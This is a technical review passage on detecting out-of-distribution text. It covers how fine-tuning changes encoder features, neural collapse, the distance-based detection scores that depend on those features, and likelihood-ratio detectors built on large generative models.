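A test for unseen classes should include equal numbers of unrelated and closely related requests, with rechecked labels, and apply one threshold to both. A test for background shifts should record whether the classifier labelled each text correctly and report selective risk alongside FPR95. Readers could then see how many rejected texts the classifier would have mislabelled.

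## What fine-tuning removes from the features

Fine-tuning seems to make the features more sensitive to the properties that the labels are based on, such as subject, relative to other properties, such as length and source. That would explain why it helps detectors identify texts from unseen classes but makes them worse at identifying texts from unseen sources.

Most researchers give some version of this account. They are less clear about whether fine-tuning removes information about an input's source from the vectors or leaves it there in a form that the usual scores don't capture. If the information is still there, a better score could recover it; otherwise, only a different encoder or different training could restore it.

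### How the classes rearrange

Uppaal and colleagues measured the average angle between pairs of class means in RoBERTa's features, and the average angle between a text's vector and the mean of its own class. They measured both before fine-tuning and after one epoch of fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss.

| ID data | Features | Between class means | Within a class | Within ÷ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
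| 20 Newsgroups | Pretrained | 1.5° | 4.3° | 2.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Fine-tuned | 91.0° | 19.6° | 0.2 |
| IMDB | Pretrained | 0.6° | 6.1° | 9.5 |
| IMDB | Fine-tuned | 87.0° | 21.8° | 0.3 |
| News Category | Pretrained | 3.1° | 9.2° | 3.0 |
| News Category | Fine-tuned | 88.7° | 33.9° | 0.4 |

Before fine-tuning, a newsgroup post is further from its own class mean than the class means are from one another, so the classes overlap heavily. After one pass through the training data, the class means are almost perpendicular to one another. The angular spread within each class also grows, but far less than the angles between classes.

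The raw angles exaggerate the change because they are measured from the origin. Adding the same long vector to every text's features would shrink all the angles without changing the distances between texts, and pretrained vectors probably share a large component like this. The ratio in the last column is more reliable because a shared component shrinks both angles by about the same factor.

The classes did tighten between the first and tenth passes, with the angle within a class falling on all three datasets. Over the same period, detection got worse for texts from other sources but better for unseen News Category topics. The extreme case was the contrastive objective on IMDB. The angle between the two class means grew from 136° to 168°, the angle within a class fell from 19.2° to 4.2°, and the share of SST-2 snippets that Mahalanobis distance accepted as in-distribution rose from 38% to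 80%.

The average separation between ID and OOD texts can grow even as detection gets worse. Uppaal and colleagues also measured how much further OOD texts lie from their nearest class mean than ID texts do. For IMDB and SST-2 under cross-entropy, this gap grew from 8.4° to 15.8° during the same ten passes in which detection deteriorated. In an invented example, every ID text starts 20° from its nearest class mean and every OOD text starts 30° away, so a detector can catch all the OOD texts. Training then moves the ID texts to 14° and splits the OOD texts evenly between 14° and 46°. The average gap grows from 10° to 16°, but the detector can no longer separate half of the OOD texts from the ID ones. Such a split would fit the account in which fine-tuning moves many unfamiliar texts into or near the known classes.

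### What probes recover during training

Chen and colleagues looked for the lost information directly using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of a text from its feature vector. One probe predicted a sentence's length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Each had 100,000 training sentences, with another 10,000 for choosing its settings and 10,000 for testing.

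Chen and colleagues ran both probes on copies of RoBERTa saved at different points during fine-tuning on SST-2. As the classifier became more accurate on SST-2's film reviews, both probes became less accurate, and so did the detection of IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution. They report similar trends on their other background-shift datasets and conclude that fine-tuning harms detection by distorting general linguistic features.

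The experiment makes that conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it, because any two quantities that fall steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. For example, accuracy on the word-order probe also fell, though identifying swapped words seems unlikely to help a detector tell long reviews from short ones. Probe accuracy and detection performance may both track how far the encoder has moved from its starting point.

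A more direct test would change one property at a time. Researchers could remove the directions that encode length from the pretrained features and see whether detection of IMDB drops sharply, or add length back to the fine-tuned features and see whether detection recovers. Chen and colleagues came closer to this when they tested gentler fine-tuning methods, because those methods recovered some of the lost detection, but the methods preserve many properties at once.

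A drop in a probe's accuracy shows only that a property has become harder to read from the vector, so the property may still be there. The margin loss works with film reviews, which suggests that some information about a text's source survives training on class labels.

### Which parts of the encoder change

Two studies of BERT outside the detection literature also suggest that fine-tuning does not erase features wholesale. In 2020, Amil Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers, though how deep the changes went varied by task. They found no large-scale loss of linguistic information, and representations of out-of-domain sentences changed less than those of in-domain sentences. In 2022, Yichu Zhou and Vivek Srikumar found that fine-tuning moved the representations of examples with different labels apart while largely preserving their original arrangement.

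Detection can be poor despite these findings. Most detectors use only the last layer, where fine-tuning tends to change the features most, and a score can fail because the directions it depends on have become small relative to the others.

*Amplifying, Not Learning*, which studies AI-written text, supports a similar conclusion, although it tests generalisation to unseen generators rather than outlier scoring. Its few-shot classifier on frozen features beat full fine-tuning, but when both had the same training data, the frozen features had an AUROC of 0.752 and the fine-tuned model 0.831. The frozen features therefore achieved about three quarters of the fine-tuned model's improvement over chance.

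The paper then splits the fine-tuned model's decision into two components. One follows a direction already present in the pretrained features, which roughly tracks how predictable a text is. The other is what fine-tuning added. On unseen generators, the inherited component scored between 0.72 and 0.86, while the added component scored only 0.55 to 0.60. Fine-tuning seems mostly to have amplified an existing difference, and the added component was of little use outside the training distribution. The experiment did not test whether an outlier detector might still benefit from the added component.

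### Neural collapse and the number of classes

If training continues for long enough, the tightening of classes approaches a simple limit. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this limit, called neural collapse, in image classifiers that they kept training after the training errors had reached zero. The features of each class shrank towards a single point. The class means became equally long and equally spaced around the overall mean, and the weights of the classification head lined up with them. With *C* classes, the cosine between any two centred class means approaches

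$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Full collapse would put the class means 93.0° apart for the 20 classes of 20 Newsgroups and 180° apart for the two classes of IMDB. After ten passes of fine-tuning, Uppaal and colleagues measured 92.2° on 20 Newsgroups with cross-entropy, and on IMDB 130.3° with cross-entropy and 167.6° with the contrastive objective. The comparison is rough because their angles don't appear to be measured from the overall mean, but the encoders were clearly moving towards collapse. They had not reached it, because texts still lay 14° from their class means under cross-entropy.

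A fully collapsed classifier with *C* classes uses only *C* − 1 feature dimensions, so one that labels film reviews as negative or positive uses a single dimension. If the encoder treated unfamiliar reviews in the same way, an SST-2 snippet and an IMDB review with the same sentiment would have identical features, and no score computed from those features could separate them.

However, neural collapse describes only what happens to the training examples and does not specify where the network puts other inputs. Podolskiy and colleagues used principal-component analysis on CLINC150 and found that OOD requests still deviated in directions where ID requests hardly varied. Concentrating the ID requests in a few directions helped detection on this dataset because the OOD requests were not confined to those directions. Collapse harms detection when OOD texts lose the same variation as ID texts.

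The number of labels may partly determine which of these happens. To separate 150 intents, an encoder must preserve many distinctions between requests, and some of these will also separate the known intents from new ones. If the encoder only has to separate praise from criticism, it can discard almost all other information in the text.

This makes Chen and colleagues' benchmark harder to interpret. All four of its background-shift tests use classifiers with two classes, while the semantic tests use classifiers with 4, 5, 12 and 150. Fine-tuned features may therefore do poorly on background shift partly because there are so few labels. Within the semantic tests, they did far worse with 4 and 5 classes than with 12 and 150. This pattern is only suggestive, because the tests with fewer classes use news items and the others use requests, which also differ in other ways. A background-shift test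 with dozens of classes would help separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of the type of shift.

### Texts that move together

In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues offered a theory of how fine-tuning distorts features. They studied a network with two linear layers, in which a matrix *B* computes the features of an input *x* and a head *v* turns them into a prediction. With half the squared error as the loss, let *r* be the prediction minus the correct answer. One training step with learning rate η changes the matrix and the features of any other input *x*′ as follows:

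$$\Delta B=-\eta\,r\,v\,x^\top,\qquad \Delta B\,x'=-\eta\,r\,(x^\top x')\,v.$$

The change to the features of *x*′ is proportional to *x*<sup>⊤</sup>*x*′, its similarity to the training example. If *x*′ is perpendicular to every training example, its features never change. Fine-tuning fits the head to the changed features, so the head no longer suits inputs whose features did not change. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can lower accuracy on shifted inputs when the pretrained features are good and the shifted inputs lie partly outside the space the training data cover. On ten image datasets with shifted test data, full fine-tuning was on average about 7 points less accurate than training only the head.

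Detection researchers often cite this result, but it concerns accuracy, not detection. An OOD text could become easier to detect if its features stay fixed while fine-tuning moves those of the ID texts away. The formula does suggest why background shifts are hard to detect. An IMDB review shares much of its vocabulary with SST-2 snippets, so training on the snippets should move the review's features in similar directions. A request about an unsupported service has less in common with any single known intent. Real encoders are not linear, so this is an analogy at best.

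### Why labels may not preserve information about source

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on a single domain must destroy information about the domain. Their proof uses mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which measures in bits how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. They assume that training finds a representation *z* of the input *x* that minimises

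$$\mathcal L=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y).$$

The first term penalises storing information about the input, and the second rewards storing information about the label *y*. Suppose a review's sentiment carries one bit, its length category carries two, and the two are independent. The loss is 3 − β for a representation that stores both and 1 − β for one that stores only sentiment. Storing length adds two to the loss without improving the prediction, so the best representation drops it.

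The theorem generalises this example by splitting the input into domain features *x*<sub>d</sub> and class features *x*<sub>y</sub>. *I*(*x*<sub>d</sub>; *z*) = 0 if all the training data come from one domain, the domain and class features are independent, and the representation *z* is as compressed as possible without losing information about the label.

Text classifiers satisfy these assumptions only loosely. Length and style are rarely independent of class, and cross-entropy has no term that penalises storing extra information. Any compression would have to come from something else, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. But weight decay is too weak in a typical fine-tuning run. Uppaal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01. If the optimiser applies the decay separately from the gradient, as their software does by default, each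 step shrinks an unused weight by one part in ten million. Ten passes through IMDB take 62,500 steps, so the total shrinkage is about 0.6%.

Layer normalisation is a more likely cause. BERT and RoBERTa rescale each token's vector at the end of every layer, which keeps its length roughly constant. If the component that separates the classes grows, the rest of the vector has to shrink. With a fixed length of 20, increasing the class component from 2 to 19 reduces the remainder from √(400 − 4) ≈ 19.9 to √(400 − 361) ≈ 6.2. This shrinks the differences between sources without erasing them, and it requires no penalty on information.

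The theorem also does not directly apply to detection, because mutual information depends on a distribution and the proof uses that of the training data. A network's output can be unaffected by all the variation in style in the training data and still change when a text has a new style. Suppose a style feature ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data, and the encoder adds max(0, style − 1) to one of its outputs. This term is zero for every training text, so it carries no information under the training distribution. A new text with a style value of 5 would still change the output by 4.

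Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice, and that their experiments do not measure mutual information. They use Fano's inequality to connect it with detection errors. For two equally likely outcomes, familiar and unfamiliar domain, the inequality says

$$H_b(e)\ge 1-I,\qquad H_b(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

where *e* is the error rate and *I* is the information that the features hold about the domain. A detector that is wrong 11% of the time has *H*<sub>b</sub> ≈ 0.5, so its features must contain at least half a bit. But a detector that does no better than guessing proves only that *I* is at least zero. The features may contain plenty of information that the detector fails to use, which Yang and colleagues also concede.

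Experiments on images, such as satellite photographs and tissue samples, show the same trade-off as experiments on text. Fine-tuning DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, lowered AUROC for images from other domains from 99.6% to 91.0%, but raised it for unseen classes from the same domain from 65.1% to 75.8%. These figures are averages over ten datasets, using nearest-neighbour distance as the detector.

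To remedy this, Yang and colleagues used the pretrained and fine-tuned features in sequence. A filter on the pretrained features first rejects any image that is further from the training data than 99% of training images are, and a detector on the fine-tuned features then checks the rest. This gave an AUROC of 99.0% for images from other domains and 73.9% for images of unseen classes. Unlike Chen and colleagues' GNOME score, which averages the scores from the two sets of features, this method can reject an image on strong evidence from the pretrained features alone. But it needs clean ID data. On a dataset of rock photographs, a few odd images, including one of a marble countertop, raised the threshold so much that the filter missed about half of the images from other domains.

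### Why a smaller difference can still give a large distance

Mahalanobis distance may still detect changes of source even if fine-tuning shrinks the direction that encodes source, because the same shrinkage reduces how much ID texts vary in that direction, and the distance divides by that variation.

The general rule is that no reversible linear change to the features affects Mahalanobis distance. If an invertible matrix *A* transforms every vector, a deviation *u* from the class mean becomes *Au* and the covariance Σ becomes *A*Σ*A*<sup>⊤</sup>. The distance is then

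$$(Au)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Au)=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u.$$

For harm to occur, something else has to happen. One possibility is that the vectors contain residual noise that does not shrink along with the signal. This noise could come from other properties of the text that happen to affect the same direction. Let δ be the shift of an OOD text along one direction, σ the spread of ID texts there, *s* the factor by which fine-tuning shrinks both, and η the spread of the noise. The squared distance contributed by the shift is

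$$D^2=\frac{(s\delta)^2}{(s\sigma)^2+\eta^2}.$$

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from a model. They use a shift of 10 and an ID spread of 1.

| Shrinkage factor *s* | *D*² without noise | *D*² with noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

Without noise, the squared distance stays at 100 however much fine-tuning shrinks the features along this direction. With noise, shrinking them by a factor of 100 leaves a shift of 0.1 against a total spread of about 0.1, so the squared distance falls to about 1, which is typical of ID text. Before fine-tuning, the noise had little effect because it was a tenth of the ID spread.

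Shrinkage of the covariance estimate has the same effect. It adds a constant to every variance, and this constant takes the place of η² in the formula. An amount of shrinkage that stabilises the estimate can therefore also hide a direction that fine-tuning has made small.

Nearest-neighbour distance does not divide by the variance, so shrinking a direction makes shifts along it harder to detect, even without noise. If fine-tuning shrinks a shift from 10 to 0.1, its contribution to the squared Euclidean distance falls from 100 to 0.01, which ordinary variation in other directions will easily hide.

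If fine-tuning only shrank the relevant directions, Mahalanobis distance should therefore beat nearest-neighbour distance on background shifts, but the two did equally badly in Chen and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned features. Either the differences between sources had become smaller than the noise, or fine-tuning had moved the OOD texts in among the ID ones. The first possibility more easily explains why the margin loss worked on film reviews, since tightening the classes might reduce the noise more than the shift. In the example, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 while *s* stays at 0.01 would raise the squared distance from 1 to 50. No experiment has tested this explanation.

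### The class subspace and a teacher that preserves the rest

The same group developed the geometric side of the argument a year later. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, also work with images. They split the covariance of the ID features into a part between classes and a part within classes:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\Sigma_{\text{between}}+\Sigma_{\text{within}}.$$

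With *C* classes, the variation between classes spans at most *C* − 1 directions. When training removes most of the variation within classes, nearly all the remaining variance lies in those directions. One measure of this is the effective rank, which counts how many directions share the variance. Seven directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 7. On six of eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The two exceptions were datasets of rock and rubbish photographs, which vary a great deal within each class.

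Yang and colleagues then prove a bound under which the nearest-neighbour scores of ID and OOD inputs are close in Wasserstein distance if both kinds of input vary little outside the class subspace and occupy similar positions inside it. This distance is the average amount by which one would have to move one set of scores to match the other.

Detection can be good even when the Wasserstein distance is small. If ID scores lie between 1.000 and 1.001 and every OOD score is 1.010, the two sets are only about 0.01 apart, yet a threshold separates them perfectly. As with Mahalanobis distance, detection depends on the size of the shift relative to the ID spread. The researchers describe the bound as a diagnostic tool and do not claim it is tight.

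Their measurements also show that some of the signal survived ordinary training. OOD images still had more energy outside the class subspace than ID images in 38 of 40 comparisons. Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to such low-variance directions, and it did better than nearest-neighbour distance on images from other domains. At a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images, Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 25.6% of ID images, compared with 35.0% for nearest-neighbour distance.

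Their remedy adds a teacher to the training. A frozen DINOv2 model computes features *u*(*x*) for each training image. The program subtracts the overall mean ū and removes the directions that separate the class means, using a projection *P*<sub>cls</sub>. A small extra head *h* then has to predict what is left from the student's own features *z*:

$$u_{\text{dom}}=(I-P_{\text{cls}})\,(u-\bar u),\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\,\big[1-\cos\big(h(z),u_{\text{dom}}\big)\big].$$

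The student can do this only if its features keep information that the labels do not require. After training, the engineer discards the teacher and the extra head, so the classifier needs no extra compute or memory to run.

With ResNet-50, an image network, as the student, the teacher reduced Mahalanobis false alarms from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for unseen classes. For nearest-neighbour distance on other domains, the final figure differs between the paper's text and its results table (20.1% or 22.7%), but both are clearly better than 35.0%. The frozen teacher's features did far better on other domains, at 1.1%, but worse on unseen classes, at 81.2%.

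The benefit almost disappeared when the student was also a DINOv2 model. False alarms on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher adds little when the student starts from the same weights. This is discouraging for the most obvious way to apply the method to text, which is to use the original RoBERTa to supervise its own fine-tuning. A different pretrained encoder might be a better teacher.

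### When feature lengths distort the distance

Mahalanobis distance can also fail when classes differ in spread, because it uses one covariance matrix for all of them. Suppose one class has a variance of 16 along some direction and an equally common class has a variance of 1. The shared estimate is 8.5. An OOD input 3 units from the tighter class's mean along that direction scores 9/8.5, or about 1.1, whereas it would score 9 using that class's own variance.

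Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced this kind of problem to the lengths of feature vectors in image models. If the features of a class were Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, their lengths should cluster around

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

In several models the lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. In one vision transformer, short vectors got low distances whether or not the image was familiar, so the detector accepted many OOD images with short vectors. Artificially lengthening the OOD vectors improved detection.

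The proposed fix is to scale every vector to length one before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. Across 44 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, this reduced average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped all but three. For the vision transformer with the length problem, FPR95 on a carefully cleaned OOD dataset fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Scaling the vectors doesn't change the encoder, so its features already contained the information needed to detect those extra images.

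Fine-tuned text encoders may have less to gain from this correction. In Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa model, the class means for CLINC150 differed in length by only about 1%, as layer normalisation would tend to produce. Müller and Hein found little or no benefit from the correction in vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied little.

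## Whether the findings hold for large generative models

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from encoders with fewer than 400 million parameters and a newly added classification head. Many engineers now classify text with generative language models, which are far larger, learn by predicting the next word, and can answer with the name of a class. Any of these differences could change how fine-tuning affects the features. In experiments on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning greatly improved the detection of unseen classes and did almost no harm in the other tests. However, the experiments did not include the kind of shift on which fine-tuned encoders did worst.

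### Features and labels from a next-word predictor

Unlike BERT, a generative model processes text only from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole text. Researchers usually use this vector, taken from the last layer, as the text's features. During pretraining, the model uses the same vector to predict the next word.

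Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, studied LLaMA, a family of generative models from Meta with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B for short). To make LLaMA a classifier, they kept its original output layer, which gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. They put each text in a short template and trained the model to continue with the class name, such as "positive". If the class name has tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>L</sub>, the loss is

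$$\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Only the tokens of the class name count, so the model gets no reward for predicting the text itself.

MSP and energy need one logit per class, but this output layer has one per vocabulary token. Liu and colleagues therefore used the logit for the first token of each class name, and renamed a class if its name began with the same token as another's.

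They trained the model with LoRA, because updating billions of weights is expensive. For a frozen weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> with *d* rows and columns, the update is the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb R^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb R^{r\times d}.$$

The constant α scales the update. In the 7B model, *d* is 4,096, so *W*<sub>0</sub> has about 16.8 million entries. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many.

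### LLaMA before fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle θ between a text's vector and that of the most similar ID example. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so cosine distance ranks texts exactly as nearest-neighbour distance does with *k* = 1.

The table gives FPR95 in per cent for the unchanged models, with Mahalanobis distance first and cosine distance second. For SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, the OOD texts came from other datasets. In the CLINC150 tests, half of the banking or travel intents were ID and the rest were OOD.

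| ID data | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| CLINC150, banking | 56.8 / 58.7 | 40.8 / 51.4 | 47.2 / 42.4 | 25.5 / 20.0 |
| CLINC150, travel | 68.0 / 73.8 | 48.5 / 73.0 | 45.8 / 52.3 | 18.2 / 7.6 |

The smaller LLaMA models follow the same pattern as RoBERTa without fine-tuning, with almost no errors on texts from other datasets and many on unseen intents. The 65B model does much better on unseen intents. Liu and colleagues describe a dramatic surge at that size, but with only four models it is hard to tell a sudden jump from uneven progress.

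Detecting texts from other datasets does not always require a large model. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning accepted only 0.2% of such texts as ID. LLaMA had a clearer advantage with SST-2, where RoBERTa-large accepted 15.2% using Mahalanobis distance and LLaMA-7B accepted none.

MSP and energy were unreliable, as one would expect from a model that has not learned to answer with class names. On 20 Newsgroups, the 7B model had an AUROC of 44.1% with MSP and 57.1% with energy.

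Compressing the 7B model also worsened detection on SST-2. The AUROC of cosine distance was 99.0% with 32-bit weights, 98.7% with 16-bit weights and 96.0% with 8-bit weights.

### Fine-tuning with few and many examples

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the 7B model. The table shows its classification accuracy, then FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance, all in per cent.

| Examples per class | Banking intents | 20 Newsgroups |
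|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – / 56.8 / 58.7 | – / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 58.9 / 100 / 51.0 | 46.3 / 100 / 4.7 |
| 5 | 88.2 / 61.4 / 25.5 | 71.3 / 7.4 / 2.3 |
| 10 | 94.9 / 42.4 / 15.7 | 79.6 / 4.2 / 1.3 |
| All | 97.3 / 23.1 / 14.7 | 94.4 / 0.3 / 0.7 |

Fine-tuning on all the training data cut the cosine detector's error on banking intents to a quarter of its original value, but barely changed the results on 20 Newsgroups. The error on travel intents fell even more, from 73.8% to 4.9%. With only ten training examples per banking intent, the fine-tuned 7B model beat the 65B model without fine-tuning, which accepted 20.0% of out-of-distribution inputs.

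The rows with few examples make the benefit of fine-tuning look smaller than it is. This is because the fine-tuned model's detector measured distances from only that many reference texts per class, while the unchanged model's detector used the full validation set.

Mahalanobis distance fails with one example per class because each class mean equals its only example. Every deviation from a class mean is then zero, so the covariance matrix is zero, and so is its usual pseudoinverse. Every text therefore gets the same score, which gives an AUROC of exactly 50%. The correction from Talur and colleagues would not help here, because it adds a fraction of the average variance, which is also zero. It might help with five or ten examples per class, where Mahalanobis distance does much worse than cosine distance on banking intents.

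The fine-tuned LLaMA also did much better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on banking intents. With Mahalanobis distance, LLaMA's AUROC was 95.8% and RoBERTa's was 82.1%. RoBERTa often misclassified questions about bills as questions about a bank balance. Larger models do not always do better, though, since BERT slightly outperformed Llama 3 in Zou and colleagues' intent detector.

### Generative training compared with a classification head

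Liu and colleagues also replaced LLaMA's output layer with a classification head and trained the model as an ordinary classifier. As training continued, distance-based detection got worse with the classification head but stayed good with generative training. In their plots, generative training split the ID texts into clusters by class but kept them separate from the OOD texts, which may explain why detection stayed good.

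A possible reason for the difference is that the original output layer already works when fine-tuning starts. Let *w*<sub>v</sub> be its weights for token *v*, and *p*<sub>v</sub> the probability it gives that token. For a class name with a single token *y*, the gradient with respect to the text's features is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}}{\partial z}=\sum_v p_v\,w_v-w_y.$$

The weights come from pretraining, and LoRA leaves them unchanged here, so the first updates move the features towards a direction that already represents the class name. A new classification head has no such direction when training starts. Training the head first reduced the harm in encoders, which fits this explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation itself.

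They write that generative training has solved the problem, which is more than their evidence supports. The comparison uses only one in-distribution dataset, SST-2, and logit-based scores still sometimes got worse when generative training went on too long.

The *VI-OOD* experiments give a rough idea of how large the difference might be. With SST-2 as ID data, Mahalanobis distance accepted 84.4% of the OOD texts as ID after LLaMA-2-7B was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but 0.4% after LLaMA-7B was trained generatively. The two studies used different model versions and training set-ups, so generative training may account for only part of that gap.

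The most important omission from Liu and colleagues' tests is background shift. They excluded IMDB when SST-2 was the ID data because both are sentiment datasets. On that pair, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa accepted most of the OOD reviews as ID. Until someone runs the same test on a generatively trained model, the trade-off could still exist in large models for texts that differ only in source.

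### Whether anisotropy explains the results for cosine distance

Features are anisotropic if they crowd into a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. Liu and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine over all pairs of *n* texts:

$$\text{anisotropy}=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\Big|\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(z_i,z_j)\Big|.$$

On CLINC150 requests, the average cosine similarity between features was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large and 0.47 to 0.55 for LLaMA-7B. The researchers concluded that LLaMA's features are isotropic, meaning evenly spread across directions, and that this is why cosine distance works so well.

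The first part of the claim is too strong. Evenly spread vectors would have an average cosine near zero, or angles of about 90°. An average of 0.5 corresponds to roughly 60°, so these vectors are much more spread out than RoBERTa's, which are about 2° apart, but still far from evenly spread.

Like the raw angles between class means, the average cosine depends on any component that all the vectors share, even if the vectors vary equally in every direction. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also reports IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions.

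The link to detection is weaker still. An unchanged RoBERTa-large has extremely anisotropic features, yet cosine distance gave it an AUROC of 99.8% with 20 Newsgroups as ID data, the same as LLaMA-7B. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts. Suppose every vector has a large first coordinate, with a known text at (10, 1, 0), a new ID text at (10, 0.9, 0.1) and an OOD text at (10, 0, 1). The cosine with the known text is 0.9999 for the ID text and 0.990 for the OOD text, so the ID text still ranks as closer even though both values are near 1.

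Cosine distance fails when the large coordinate varies for reasons unrelated to the shift. An ID text at (3, 1, 0) has a cosine of only 0.975 with the known text, so it looks less familiar than the OOD text. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between token vectors in several transformers. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions that vary a lot, which may be why it wrongly accepted only 15.2% of the OOD texts on RoBERTa-large with SST-2 as ID data, compared with 41.4% for cosine distance. Anisotropy can therefore hurt cosine distance, but it does not always.

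Large generative models may have the same problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models by how well they matched human labels for pairs of sentences. Replacing cosine with the best alternative raised the rank correlation by 0.067 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.057 for RoBERTa, but by only 0.004 for another 7B model, which was trained to produce sentence embeddings. Removing the few dominant directions nearly eliminated the alternatives' advantage. A similar removal test on RoBERTa's features, with detection as the task, would show how much anisotropy affects detection.

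Liu and colleagues also use anisotropy to explain why the fine-tuned RoBERTa confused bills with bank balances. But they measured it in the pretrained features, and Uppaal and colleagues' measurements of the angles between classes showed that fine-tuning changes anisotropy.

The advantage of cosine distance is also more limited than the paper suggests, so there is less to explain. On the unchanged LLaMA models, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in ten of the sixteen tests, cosine distance had the higher AUROC in five, and the two tied in one. Cosine distance has a clear advantage after fine-tuning on few examples, when there are too few texts to estimate a covariance matrix.

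### Comparing the probabilities from two models

A generative model also gives every text a probability, which a detector can use without reading any features. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared the probability from the original model, *p*<sub>base</sub>, with the one from a fine-tuned copy, *p*<sub>ft</sub>:

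$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{ft}}(x)}=\sum_{t}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big].$$

Fine-tuning here means further training on next-word prediction, using the ID texts without labels. This rewards the model for learning everything typical of those texts, including their style and source. Like GNOME, the likelihood ratio uses both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, but it compares probabilities instead of distances between features.

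The base model stands in for the unknown distribution of OOD texts. If it matched that distribution exactly, and the fine-tuned model matched the ID distribution, no other score could detect more OOD texts at the same false-alarm rate.

The ratio avoids the length problem of plain likelihood. Suppose a 289-token newsgroup post has an average log-likelihood per token of −3.0 under the base model and −2.7 under the fine-tuned one, while a 50-token text from another dataset averages −3.0 and −3.1. The fine-tuned model's totals are −780 for the post and −155 for the other text, so by plain likelihood the post looks far less familiar. Subtracting these totals from the base model's gives log ratios of −87 for the post and +5 for the other text, which correctly ranks the other text as less familiar.

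The table gives AUROC in per cent for Llama 2 and, in the last column, for an encoder with Mahalanobis distance. In that column, the first two rows use an unchanged RoBERTa, and the other three use Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes on labels.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 6.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
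| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 75.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| ROSTD | Other requests | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | Two held-out intents | 91.2 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | Other requests | 82.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 98.2 |

The ratio sums evidence over tokens, so long ID texts can still get an extra advantage over short OOD texts. This length effect cannot explain the result on IMDB, whose reviews are nearly as long as newsgroup posts.

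On CLINC150, the ratio does much worse than the encoder trained with labels, with an FPR95 of 38.4% compared with 9.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help most when there are 150 intents to learn from. The range of topics may also matter, because a model trained on requests about so many topics probably also gets better at predicting requests that fit none of them.

Larger models do not always detect out-of-distribution text better. In 2022, Di Jin and colleagues used GPT-2 and found that the ratio performed worse than a contrastive method. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with 7B models. But going from 7B to 13B made almost no difference on intents, and the larger model did worse in three of four tests of spam detection without spam examples.

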